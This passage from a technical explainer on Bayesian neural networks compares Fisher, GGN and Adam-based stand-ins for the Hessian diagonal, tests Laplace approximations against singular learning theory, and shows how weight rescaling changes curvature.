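- A normalisation layer divides by a standard deviation that itself depends on the preceding weights, so an output may contain a term like w/√(w² + c). Batch normalisation is an exception when it uses stored statistics, since it then divides by a constant.

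When the trained network is not at a minimum, a diagonal entry h_ii of the Hessian can be negative. Khan, Nielsen and colleagues (2018) warn in *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam* that a variational method that uses the Hessian diagonal can then produce negative variances and break down.

### Substitutes for the Hessian diagonal

The table lists the main ways to calculate or replace h_ii in a classifier. Let d_n(y) be the derivative, with respect to weight i, of −log p(y | x_n), the loss that example n would have if its label were y.

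| Quantity | Formula for weight i | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian diagonal | h_ii | One Hessian-vector product per weight |
| Random-vector estimate | average of v_i (Hv)_i over random vectors v | One Hessian-vector product per vector |
| GGN, or exact Fisher | (1/N) Σ_n Σ_y p(y \| x_n) d_n(y)² | One gradient per example and class |
| Fisher with sampled labels | (1/N) Σ_n d_n(ỹ_n)², with ỹ_n drawn from the network | One gradient per example |
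| Empirical Fisher | (1/N) Σ_n d_n(y_n)², with observed labels y_n | One gradient per example |
| Adam's average | running average of squared batch gradients | None beyond training |

To get a precision, multiply any of the first five by N and add α. Adam's average also needs a correction for batch size.

The GGN and the Fisher information agree because of how the gradient depends on the label. With two classes, let p be the probability of one label and s the slope of its log-odds. The derivative is −(1 − p)s if that label occurs and ps if the other one does. Its mean square, with labels drawn from the network, is

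p(1 − p)²s² + (1 − p)p²s² = p(1 − p)s²,

which is the example's contribution to the GGN. Kunstner and colleagues give the general result for the usual losses, which they take from James Martens.

Sampling one label per example gives an unbiased but sometimes noisy estimate of the Fisher. If the network gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, about 1% of the draws contribute 99% of the estimate. With 50,000 examples, that is about 500 draws and a relative error of roughly 4%. With 500 examples, it is about five draws and an error close to 45%.

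Random-vector estimates use only products of the Hessian with a vector. If each entry of v is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then

v_i (Hv)_i = h_ii + Σ_{j≠i} h_ij v_i v_j,

and the sum averages to zero. The variance of one estimate is the sum of h_ij² over the other weights, so the method is least reliable when weights are strongly coupled. In the earlier example of 1,000 weights that share one steep direction equally, every entry of H is 0.01. A single estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.32, and a 10% error requires about 100,000 vectors, while 1,000 products would give the exact diagonal. *WinQ* (2026) uses the same kind of random vectors to estimate a Hessian's spectrum. That is an easier problem because it averages over all the weights.

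### When the empirical Fisher misleads

The names of these matrices often cause errors. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the version with labels drawn from the model, because the inputs are empirical. Many machine-learning papers call the version with observed labels "the Fisher". Khan and colleagues use squared gradients at the observed labels and call them the GGN.

Kunstner and colleagues argue that using observed labels changes more than the sampling noise. In regression with unit noise variance, an example with residual r and output slope s contributes s² to the Fisher but r²s² to the empirical Fisher. As the fit improves, the Fisher approaches the Hessian, but the empirical Fisher goes to zero, so the posterior variance estimated from it rises towards the prior variance.

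The two matrices agree at a minimum if the model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data to find them, because the observed labels then resemble draws from the network. For the coin that lands heads in 70 of 100 tosses, the empirical Fisher at the minimum is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which equals the curvature found earlier. The training labels don't resemble draws from a large network that has fitted all of them. If the network gives each correct label a probability of 0.99, about 1% of the labels drawn from it would differ from the training labels.

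Good accuracy doesn't guarantee that the empirical Fisher matches the curvature either. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression to data that satisfied its assumptions and to data that didn't. The misspecified models reached at least 85% accuracy, compared with 73% for the well-specified one, but their empirical Fisher was a poor match for the curvature. They show that this error can be arbitrarily large even at the minimum and with plenty of data. When they used each matrix to rescale gradient steps on one regression data set, the two sometimes gave almost opposite directions.

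They recommend the true Fisher for measuring curvature in virtually all cases, because sampling labels from the network takes no more computation than using the observed ones. They suggest that the empirical Fisher may work in training algorithms because it measures the noise in stochastic gradients rather than curvature.

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, tested how much the choice matters in elastic weight consolidation (EWC). This method trains a network on a new task while penalising changes to weights with large Fisher entries on earlier tasks. The test split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, and the table shows the mean of 30 runs at each method's best penalty strength.

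| Fisher calculation | Accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9% | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 |
| Sampled labels | 83.8% | 817 |
| Observed labels | 83.3% | 817 |
| Squared batch gradients | 83.4% | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 |

van de Ven concludes that exact calculation is substantially better and that it is preferable to use fewer examples than to approximate the labels. The ranking is less secure than that suggests. The gap between the exact and observed-label versions is 1.6 points, and the standard errors are 0.65 and 0.77, so it is only about 1.6 times its own standard error if the runs are independent. On the easier Split MNIST, every version scored about 99%.

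The best penalty strength differed far more between methods than the accuracy did. On Split MNIST, the best penalty was orders of magnitude larger with squared batch gradients than with the exact Fisher. Tuning the penalty in EWC can compensate for an error in overall scale, but a posterior variance has no such adjustable multiplier.

### Correcting Adam's running average

Adam keeps a running average, v_i, of the squared gradient for each weight, so training with Adam produces a candidate for the Fisher diagonal without extra computation. But Adam averages the gradients within a batch before squaring them, while the empirical Fisher squares each example's gradient before averaging.

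Khan and colleagues calculated the difference. For random batches of M examples drawn from N, the expected squared batch gradient is

w F_i + (1 − w) ḡ_i², with w = (N − M) / (M(N − 1)),

where F_i is the empirical Fisher entry and ḡ_i is the gradient of the mean loss over all the data. When M is much smaller than N, w is about 1/M. If ḡ_i is also close to zero, then

F_i ≈ M v_i,

and the precision is approximately N M v_i + α. With a batch size of 256, leaving out M makes the data's contribution 256 times too small. When M = N, the squared gradient contains no information about curvature.

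The corrected estimate is too high when the mean gradient ḡ_i is not zero, because the batch multiplier also multiplies ḡ_i². With N = 50,000, M = 256 and F_i = 0.01, a mean gradient of 0.005 raises the estimate from 0.01 to 0.016.

Khan and colleagues' algorithm Vadam uses squared batch gradients without multiplying by M. In their experiments on a logistic regression problem with 683 examples, Vadam's approximate posterior moved closer to the best mean-field Gaussian as the batches became smaller. With one example per batch, it closely matched the posterior from a version that squares individual gradients.

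Adam's average is also out of date, since it includes gradients from earlier weights. At the default decay rate of 0.999, its memory is about 1,000 steps, not the roughly 10,000 stated in *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared the average with the empirical Fisher in six settings, including merging models and removing unimportant weights, and found similar performance overall. Calculating the Fisher took between 2.5 seconds and more than 14 hours, while loading Adam's average took less than a second.

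Most of these tasks depend only on the relative sizes of the entries, so they don't test whether N M v_i gives the right variance. The exception is EWC, which also depends on their absolute sizes. On a ten-task version of CIFAR-100, EWC reached 76.0% accuracy with the empirical Fisher. With Adam's average, it reached 75.3% after rescaling but only 61.5% without it. Li and colleagues found that multiplying by the size of the data set worked best, but say that they have no formal justification for this factor, which also differs from the factor of M in the theorem. Even when suitably rescaled, Adam's average estimates the empirical Fisher and shares its problems.

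### Using the linear model's own optimum

Replacing H with the GGN gives a valid precision matrix at any weights, but it doesn't make the gradient zero. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, deal with this by changing the model. They replace the network with its tangent at the trained weights,

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ̃) + J(x)(θ − θ̃),

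where J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs at θ̃. As Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023) note in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, the GGN is the exact Hessian of this linear model. With the usual losses and a Gaussian prior, the energy of the linear model has a single minimum, θ⋆, even if the network has none. For squared error, θ⋆ is the lowest point of the parabola from the start of this section, θ̃ − A⁻¹g, with the GGN in A.

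Antorán and colleagues keep the GGN calculated at θ̃, so the data's contribution to each weight's precision, N G_ii, doesn't change. Only α changes. They tune it by maximising the marginal likelihood, but use the norm of θ⋆ instead of θ̃ in the earlier formula for the prior variance, ‖θ‖²/γ. They alternate between finding θ⋆ for the current α and updating α.

Normalisation layers also require a change to the prior. Doubling the weights before such a layer halves the network's slopes with respect to those weights, which divides their GGN entries by four. Their prior precision should also fall by a factor of four, so that their standard deviations double with the weights. A single α can't do this without also changing the prior for the other weights, so Antorán and colleagues recommend a separate α for each normalised group, in practice usually one per layer. They prove that the uncertainty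 in the predictions then doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights.

The experiments keep each network's mean predictions fixed and change only the variances. The scores are negative log-likelihoods on test data, so lower is better. The U-Net's scores can be negative because it reconstructs images and so predicts continuous values.

| Network | θ̃, one α | θ̃, α per layer | θ⋆, one α | θ⋆, α per layer |
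|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Small ResNet, batch normalisation | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| U-Net | −1.164 | −1.703 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| ResNet-50, no normalisation | 0.412 | 0.360 | 0.249 | 0.193 |

The first three networks were small enough to use the full curvature matrix, while the ResNet-50s used KFAC. Using θ⋆ helped in every row except the transformer with one α per layer, where it made no difference. The ResNet-50 without normalisation also improved, so normalisation can't be the only source of the problem. But a simplified formula, which is exact only for fully normalised networks with a dense last layer, gave that network an even better score of 0.096. Finding the linear model's optimum more accurately therefore doesn't always improve predictions.

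Training for longer does not remove the need for the repair. Antorán and colleagues compared the predictive distributions obtained with θ̃ and θ⋆ at several stages of training, including the point where early stopping would have ended it. The distributions moved further apart as training continued, in networks with and without normalisation layers.

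## When is a network's posterior close to Gaussian?

Replacing the Hessian with the GGN guarantees a valid Gaussian, but the network's posterior may have a quite different shape. In the coin example, the error in the Laplace variance fell from 13% to 1.4% as the number of tosses rose from 10 to 100. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem extends this pattern to models with many parameters, but neural networks violate most of its conditions.

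### The Bernstein-von Mises theorem

Suppose the data come from the model itself, with some true setting of the weights. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem guarantees that, as the number of examples N grows, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights, with a precision of N times the Fisher information at the true weights. The prior stops mattering, as long as it gives some probability to the region around the true weights. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2024) describes the theorem as the Bayesian counterpart of the classical result that, over repeated experiments, the best-fitting weights scatter around the true weights with the same covariance as this Gaussian. A 95% posterior interval therefore contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments.

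The theorem has three main conditions:

- Only one setting of the weights produces the true distribution, and the fit is clearly worse everywhere else.
- The Fisher information at that setting is invertible, so the expected loss curves upwards in every direction.
- There are many more examples than parameters. The classical version keeps the number of parameters fixed while N grows.

A coin that sometimes lands heads and sometimes tails meets all three conditions. A network fails the first because swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves its function unchanged. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ such arrangements. These arrangements alone would do little harm, since each could have its own Gaussian peak and the Laplace approximation describes only one peak. The other two conditions cause more trouble.

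### How many examples are enough?

Most results on this question use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

Katsevich (2023), in *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, splits the distance between a posterior and its Laplace approximation into a leading term, which comes from the third derivative of the loss, and a smaller remainder. For a single weight with a flat prior, the leading term is

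0.133 × |L‴| / (L″)^(3/2) / √N,

with both derivatives taken at the minimum. The ratio measures how much the curvature changes over one posterior standard deviation. For 7 heads in 10 tosses, L″ is 0.21 and L‴ is −0.084, so the term is 0.037, while the exact distance is about 0.045. For 70 heads in 100 tosses, the term is 0.012. In linear regression the third derivative is zero, and so is the error.

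With d weights, the third derivative has an entry for every triple of weights. After rescaling so that every direction has unit variance, a random draw from the Gaussian lies about √d from the centre. Few draws point in the direction where the cubic term is largest, and averaging over all draws gives an error of order d/√N. Earlier proofs used bounds based on the largest possible cubic term at that distance, which gives an error of order d^(3/2)/√N, so they needed N to be much larger than d³.

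Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How Good Is Your Laplace Approximation of the Bayesian Posterior?*, proved an upper bound of this order without assuming that the loss is convex. Katsevich then proved that the distance is of order d/√N for an idealised version of logistic regression, so the requirement that N be much larger than d² can't be relaxed in general. The 2024 paper extends the improvement to the Bernstein-von Mises theorem for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression.

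These bounds also contain a factor that depends on the model. Katsevich shows that this factor stays below a constant in logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. But it is at least √d when the parameters are the probabilities of d + 1 possible outcomes, so the older requirement of d³ applies again.

ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 270,000 weights. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, d/√N is about 1,200. Since the distance can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative for this network unless the model-dependent factor is tiny. Reducing d/√N to 0.1 would take about 7 trillion images. With 50,000 images, a model could have only about 22 weights to reach the same ratio.

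An uninformative upper bound doesn't prove that the posterior is far from Gaussian. Total variation is also a demanding measure when there are many weights, because small errors add up. For example, if 270,000 separate coins are each tossed 50,000 times and land heads 70% of the time, the Laplace variance of each coin's log-odds is correct to within about 0.003%, but the total variation distance between the joint posterior and its Gaussian approximation is about 0.5. An approximation that is poor by this measure could still be good enough for someone who only needs the variance of each weight.

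Conversely, a small total variation distance doesn't guarantee accurate means or variances, as Kasprzak and colleagues point out. For example, moving 1% of a distribution's probability to points 100 standard deviations from the mean, half on each side, changes the total variation distance by only 0.01 but makes the variance about 100 times as large.

They therefore bound the error in the covariance matrix separately. As a fraction of the variance, this bound also shrinks as 1/√N, but it grows as d^(3/2) when the weights have similar curvature, a factor of about 630,000 for the network above. The proof also requires a unique best fit, a loss with three derivatives near that fit, and a smallest posterior eigenvalue that is large compared with the third derivative. Swapping hidden units gives other equally good fits, so the best fit is not unique, and the kinks in ReLU networks can leave the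 loss without the required derivatives.

### Counting only the directions that the data determine

Setting d to all 270,000 weights may be too pessimistic if the data determine only a few directions. *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (Spokoiny, 2022) replaces d with an effective dimension that depends on both the prior and the data. For a Gaussian prior with the same precision for every weight, this effective dimension equals MacKay's effective number of parameters, γ.

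Spokoiny's bound on the total variation distance is of order √(γ³/N). Ignoring constants, for N = 50,000 examples the bound is 0.14 when γ = 10 but 400 when γ = 2,000. For events that are symmetric about the MAP estimate, the bound improves to order γ³/N, which is 0.02 when γ = 10.

A network's effective dimension depends on the amount of data. Kasprzak and colleagues note that in logistic regression with a fixed prior, it approaches the full number of parameters as the data grow. Every direction eventually counts toward it except those with no curvature.

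Spokoiny's proof requires the loss to be convex, at least over the region where the prior puts most of its probability. This is the main obstacle to applying it to networks, and Spokoiny acknowledges that the requirement seems unrealistic for deep ones. The tangent model used by Antorán and colleagues has a convex loss, so the bound can apply to its posterior. However, the bound can't measure how much the tangent model's posterior differs from the network's.

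### Models whose best fit is not a single point

Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good*, call a model regular if different weights always give different distributions and the Fisher information is invertible everywhere. A model that fails either test is singular. The smallest useful example has two weights that only matter through their product:

y = w₁w₂x + noise.

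If the noise has variance 1 and the inputs have a mean square of 1, the mean loss is ½(w₁w₂ − c)² plus a constant, where c is the slope that fits the data best.

When c = 1, the best fits are all the points on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1). At each of these points, the Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁² and off-diagonal entries of 1. Its determinant is w₁²w₂² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is always zero. More data make the loss steeper across the curve, but it stays flat along the curve. At (1, 1) both diagonal entries are 1, so with 10,000 examples each weight appears, from the diagonal alone, to have a standard deviation of 0.01, although any nonzero w₁ fits the data equally well when w₂ = 1/w₁.

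The forum discussion *My impression of singular learning theory* examines the case c = 0, where the loss is ½w₁²w₂². The best fits form two lines, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0, which cross at the origin. The entire Hessian is zero there, but the loss still rises in most directions. Along the line w₁ = w₂, for example, it equals ½w₁⁴.

ReLU networks have the same problem. Wei and colleagues prove that if a network can represent the true function and at least one hidden unit has a non-zero weight or bias, the Hessian of the expected loss has a zero eigenvalue at every optimal setting of the weights. Their proof rescales the weights in a way that leaves the function unchanged, much as moving along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 does here. The zero eigenvalue is a property of the expected loss, so no amount of data can remove it.

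### A minimum with no curvature

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, with mean loss w⁴ and a Gaussian prior with variance 1. The second derivative of the loss is 12w², which is zero at the minimum, so the Laplace precision is N × 0 + 1 = 1 for any N, and the approximation is the same as the prior.

The exact posterior is proportional to exp(−N w⁴ − w²/2). For N = 10,000 its variance is about 0.0034, so the Laplace variance of 1 is nearly 300 times too large. At w = 1, one Laplace standard deviation from the minimum, the loss adds 10,000 to the negative log posterior, so the posterior density there is practically zero.

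| N | Laplace variance | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0034 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.00034 |

When the loss near its minimum is shaped like w^4, a hundredfold increase in the data makes the variance of w ten times smaller, compared with a hundred times smaller for a quadratic minimum. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes the general case, in which the width of a valley shaped like w^(2k) shrinks as N^(−1/(2k)). The data do determine the quartic weight, though more slowly than a quadratic one, but its Hessian diagonal entry at the minimum is zero, as it is for a weight that has no effect on the loss.

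The two crossing lines are an intermediate case. With unit priors on both weights and 10,000 examples, the Laplace approximation at the origin gives each weight a variance of 1, but the exact variance is 0.19. The posterior is shaped like a cross, with most of its probability close to one line or the other. Even a Gaussian centred on the origin with the correct covariance would describe this posterior poorly, because the Gaussian would be round.

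### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces curvature with a measure of volume. Take all the weights near a minimum whose expected loss is within ε of the lowest value, and let V(ε) be the volume they occupy. For a quadratic minimum in d dimensions, V shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2) as ε goes to zero, and the Hessian determines only the constant in front. Watanabe's more general law is

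V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^η × (−log ε)^(m−1),

where η is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The law requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Wei and colleagues state that η equals d/2 for a regular model and is at most d/2 for a singular one, provided the model can represent the truth.

For the loss w⁴, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so η = ¼ instead of the regular value of ½. If the loss is quadratic in some directions and exactly flat in the rest, η is half the number of quadratic directions. On the two lines, η = ½ everywhere, but m = 2 at the crossing and m = 1 elsewhere, so the volume near the crossing is larger only by a logarithmic factor.

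The learning coefficient also corrects the Laplace formula for the marginal likelihood. In a regular model, the negative log marginal likelihood grows as N times the lowest loss plus (d/2) log N. Watanabe showed that the second term becomes η log N in a singular model. For the loss w⁴ with a unit prior and 10,000 examples, the Laplace formula gives a marginal likelihood of 1, the same as with no data, while the exact value is 0.072.

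η is a single number for a whole neighbourhood of weights. It can show that the Hessian gives a false picture of the posterior's volume, but it can't supply a corrected variance for weight i.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Calculating η exactly is usually impossible for a network, but one can estimate it from samples. In a quadratic valley, random draws from the posterior raise the summed loss by ½ on average for each direction that the data determine. For the loss w⁴ with a flat prior, the average rise is exactly ¼. In both cases the average equals η, which suggests the estimate

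η̂ = Nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the trained weights).

The samples come from a tempered posterior, in which β multiplies the summed loss. Watanabe proved that with β proportional to 1/log N, the estimate is correct on average in the limit of large N, under certain conditions. His conditions include restricting the samples to a bounded region around the minimum. In practice, researchers replace this restriction with a Gaussian factor centred on the starting weights.

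Wei and colleagues tried a version of this method on a ReLU network with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 weights. A regular model of that size would have η = 10.5 (they print 10.75). Their estimate of η rose as the true function became more complicated, as the theory predicts. For the most complicated function, the optimal weights form a five-dimensional surface. If the loss were quadratic in the other 16 directions, η would be 8, but the estimate was less than a tenth of that. Wei and colleagues conclude that the loss does not behave like a quadratic there. They used only 1,000 examples and a prior standard deviation of 50, so the sample may also have been too small for the limiting formula to hold.

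They also tested the Laplace approximation directly. They trained small networks, fixed the early layers and compared several ways of handling uncertainty in the last layer or the last two. On new data, the Laplace versions had errors at least ten times as large as those of HMC or the trained network alone. They expected this for the last two layers, because that part of the model is singular. But the approximation also did badly for the last layer alone, which is regular and where they had expected it to be sound. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior for a last linear layer is exactly Gaussian, so singularity can't explain that failure. Some detail of how they calculated the covariance may have affected both results.

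Samplers are a further source of doubt, because a common one, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), may not converge when the posterior is singular. SGLD takes ordinary training steps and adds random noise to each. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain that the usual convergence proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. Even deep linear networks exceed that limit. These networks multiply the input by several matrices in turn, with no activation functions between them, so the loss is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers.

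Deep linear networks are useful for testing samplers because they are singular, like the product w₁w₂, and mathematicians have recently worked out their learning coefficients exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated networks with up to about 100 million weights, started five samplers at optimal weights and compared the estimated coefficients with the exact values. Every sampler seemed able to give accurate estimates on average at some step size. At the step sizes where plain SGLD did so, however, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Two versions of SGLD that adapt the step to each weight, as the training algorithms RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs.

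Accuracy also depended on where the sampler started. SGLD's estimates were too low at the most singular weights. At more typical optimal weights, SGLD was accurate, but the two adaptive versions' estimates were too high. The comparison at typical weights used networks with at most about 10,000 weights, because the exact calculation is too slow for larger ones.

Choosing the step size is harder for a real network because nobody knows the right answer. Hitchcock and Hoogland tried the samplers on attention heads in a small language model, where they could only check whether the estimates were consistent. The RMSProp version was more consistent and failed obviously when the step was too large, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning. The benchmark supports using these samplers to measure how volume scales near a minimum. It doesn't test the variances of individual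 weights, and many of those could be wrong even when a sampler gets the overall volume right.

### Does the large-data limit describe trained networks?

Singular learning theory describes what happens as the number of training examples grows and the network stays the same size, but real networks often have more weights than examples. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theorems are correct but probably don't apply at realistic sample sizes, because in the worst case the number of examples needed to guarantee the theory's predictions grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

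The posterior can approach its limit very slowly, as it does in the example of the crossing lines. In the limit, the posterior concentrates at the crossing, because the crossing has the largest volume nearby. Each weight has a variance of 0.19 with 10,000 examples, and still has a variance of 0.10 with 100 million.

The essay's second objection is that the theory requires exact singularities. Almost any small change to the expected loss gives a flat direction some curvature, and the model then behaves like a regular one in the limit of infinite data, apart from symmetries built into the architecture. One example is a weight matrix factorised into two smaller matrices. The theory makes a useful prediction if some of the weight matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, the singular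 values tend to decrease gradually without a clear gap, and the theory then predicts the wrong growth rate for the marginal likelihood, according to the essay.

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* is mainly about whether the theory explains why networks perform well on new data, but it also points out that ReLU networks don't have an analytic loss. The essay considers this harmless on its own, since smooth functions can approximate ReLU closely, but potentially misleading when combined with infinite data, because the limit may depend on details that the approximation changes.

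These objections limit what singular learning theory can predict, but they don't justify the Laplace approximation, which also relies on a large-data limit. We can test this by adding a little curvature to the earlier example, so that the mean loss is w⁴ + 0.0005w². The second derivative at the minimum is now 0.001, which makes the model regular, so the Laplace variance must become accurate with enough data.

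| N | Laplace variance | Exact variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.0033 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00028 | 3.6 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0000100 | 0.0000091 | 1.1 |

With 10,000 examples, the exact variance is almost the same as for w⁴ alone. The curvature makes up 10 of the 11 units of precision in the Laplace approximation, so this weight passes the test for a negligible prior fairly well, but the Laplace variance is still too large by a factor of 27. A weight can therefore have a clearly positive Hessian entry and a proper minimum even when its loss is not close to quadratic over the range that matters. The quickest check is to move the weight by one predicted standard deviation and see how much the summed loss rises, which should be about half a unit but is about 83 here.

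### What a prior does for flat directions

One defence of the Laplace approximation is that the prior adds α to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so the precision matrix is invertible even in a singular model and every variance is finite. Spokoiny gives this defence a theoretical basis by showing that in high dimensions the prior's influence need not vanish as it does in the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, and that the prior can keep the effective dimension small.

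Inverting the full precision matrix gives quite accurate marginal variances in the example with w₁w₂ = 1. With unit priors and 10,000 examples, one MAP estimate lies almost exactly at (1, 1). The precision matrix there has diagonal entries of 10,000 and off-diagonal entries of 9,998. Its inverse gives each weight a marginal variance of 0.25, while the exact value on that branch of the curve is about 0.23. The conditional variance, which is the reciprocal of the diagonal entry, is 0.0001. As an estimate of the marginal variance, it is too small by a factor of more than 2,000.

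Almost all of the 0.25 comes from the prior, so it would stay about the same with a million examples. The Gaussian also has the wrong shape, because it stretches along a straight line through (1, 1) while the posterior follows a curve. At draws from the Gaussian, the posterior's energy rises by about 940 on average, whereas the quadratic approximation predicts a rise of 1. The posterior also has a second branch, where both weights are negative. Across both branches, each weight has a mean of zero and a variance of 1.43.

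Adding a prior precision helps less when the loss has no curvature at the minimum but rises further away. For the loss w⁴ with N = 10,000, a prior precision of 1 limits the Laplace variance to 1, while the exact variance is 0.0034. A narrower prior would reduce the error, but only by imposing a limit that the data already provide. The prior precision would have to be about 300 to match the exact variance, and it would have to increase in proportion to √N as more data arrived.

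## Does the answer change when the weights are rescaled?

In the example with w₁w₂ = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but the Hessian's diagonal entries are 1 and 1 at (1, 1) and 0.01 and 100 at (10, 0.1). The same rescaling is possible at every hidden unit of a ReLU network, because multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by that constant leaves the function unchanged.

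### How rescaling changes the diagonal

For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). If we multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by c, its output grows by a factor of c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the growth. With v for the incoming weights and u for the outgoing ones,

L(cv, u/c) = L(v, u).

This holds for all v and u, so we can differentiate both sides twice with respect to one incoming weight. The chain rule gives a factor of c for each derivative on the left:

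c² h_ii(cv, u/c) = h_ii(v, u).

The diagonal entry for an incoming weight therefore falls by a factor of c². By the same argument with 1/c in place of c, the diagonal entry for an outgoing weight rises by a factor of c². An off-diagonal entry that links an incoming weight to an outgoing one doesn't change.

The table shows how c = 10 affects two weights that start with the same size and curvature, for N = 50,000. The standard deviations are conditional and leave out the prior.

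| | Weight w | h_ii | N h_ii | Standard deviation | w² h_ii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming, before | 0.5 | 0.01 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.0025 |
| Incoming, after | 5 | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.0025 |
| Outgoing, before | 0.5 | 0.01 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.0025 |
| Outgoing, after | 0.05 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0025 |

The two weights began with equal curvatures and now differ by a factor of 10,000, although the network computes exactly what it did before.

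### Variances have units

The variances should change when the weights are rescaled, just as they do when a length is converted to different units. A length with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has a variance of 0.01 in square metres and 100 in square centimetres, but we know it equally well in either unit. In the table, the standard deviation is 9% of the weight's size in every row. When the prior is negligible, rescaling a displacement along with the weights leaves its energy unchanged, so the whole rescaled Gaussian gives the same probability to the same set of functions. This argument applies to both marginal and conditional variances.

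Raw values of h_ii do not measure the relative importance of weights. If they did, the rescaling would have made the outgoing weight 10,000 times as important as the incoming one without changing the network's behaviour.

The product w_i² h_ii avoids this problem because rescaling multiplies w_i² by c² and divides h_ii by c². It measures how sensitive the loss is to a percentage change in the weight. Raising any weight in the table by 10% adds ½ × 0.1² × 0.0025 = 0.0000125 to the mean loss, or about 0.6 to the summed loss. With a broad prior, N w_i² h_ii is the square of the weight's distance from zero, measured in conditional standard deviations. Here it is 125, so the weight is about 11 standard deviations from zero. Some pruning methods rank weights by w_i² h_ii.

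Measures that apply one scaling factor to a whole layer are less robust. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a curvature measure by the layer's squared weight norm, so the product doesn't change when the whole layer is rescaled. But rescaling individual neurons can still change flatness measures, as *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out. Suppose a layer has two units, each with a squared norm of 1 and diagonal entries that add up to 1. The layer's squared norm times its total curvature is 2 × 2 = 4. Rescaling one unit by c = 10 changes this to 101 × 1.01, or about 102. The entry-by-entry product w_i² h_ii doesn't change under either kind of rescaling.

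### Sharp minima that generalise

Networks that generalise well to new data tend to lie at flatter minima, and many researchers had taken flatness to be the reason. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the rescaling rule to criticise this explanation. They proved that if a ReLU network has a non-zero Hessian at a minimum, there is an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is as large as one likes. The network computes the same function at both minima, so it does equally well on new data.

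Rescaling the weights can make a deeper network sharp in many directions at once. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can raise at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen bound. With r = 10,000 and n = 640, at least 9,360 eigenvalues can exceed the bound.

The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show that training finds these very sharp minima. The proofs also concern the loss without weight decay. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, object that the rescaling argument fails once training includes a penalty, because rescaling changes the penalty even though it doesn't change the fit.

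One paper proposes measuring flatness by the sum of e_k/(e_k + λ) over the eigenvalues e_k, which is MacKay's effective number of parameters γ. It reports experiments with three kinds of small network on three image datasets, with varying weight decay and amounts of data. The networks were ranked by several measures calculated from the Fisher information on the training data. The rank correlation with the gap between training and test performance was 0.84 for γ, 0.68 for a version that used only the diagonal, 0.28 for the plain sum of the diagonal entries, and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue. Comparing each entry with λ therefore made the diagonal much more informative. Part of the improvement may come from λ itself, since it varied between networks and the plain sum doesn't contain it.

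### The prior chooses among equivalent networks

A Gaussian prior with the same precision α for every weight gives some equivalent networks a higher density than others. With α = 25, the two weights in the table contribute 6.25 to the posterior's energy before the rescaling and 312.5 after it, so the posterior density is lower by a factor of e³⁰⁶ at the rescaled weights, even though the fit is identical.

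We can find the scale that the prior prefers by minimising

(α/2) (c²‖v‖² + ‖u‖²/c²)

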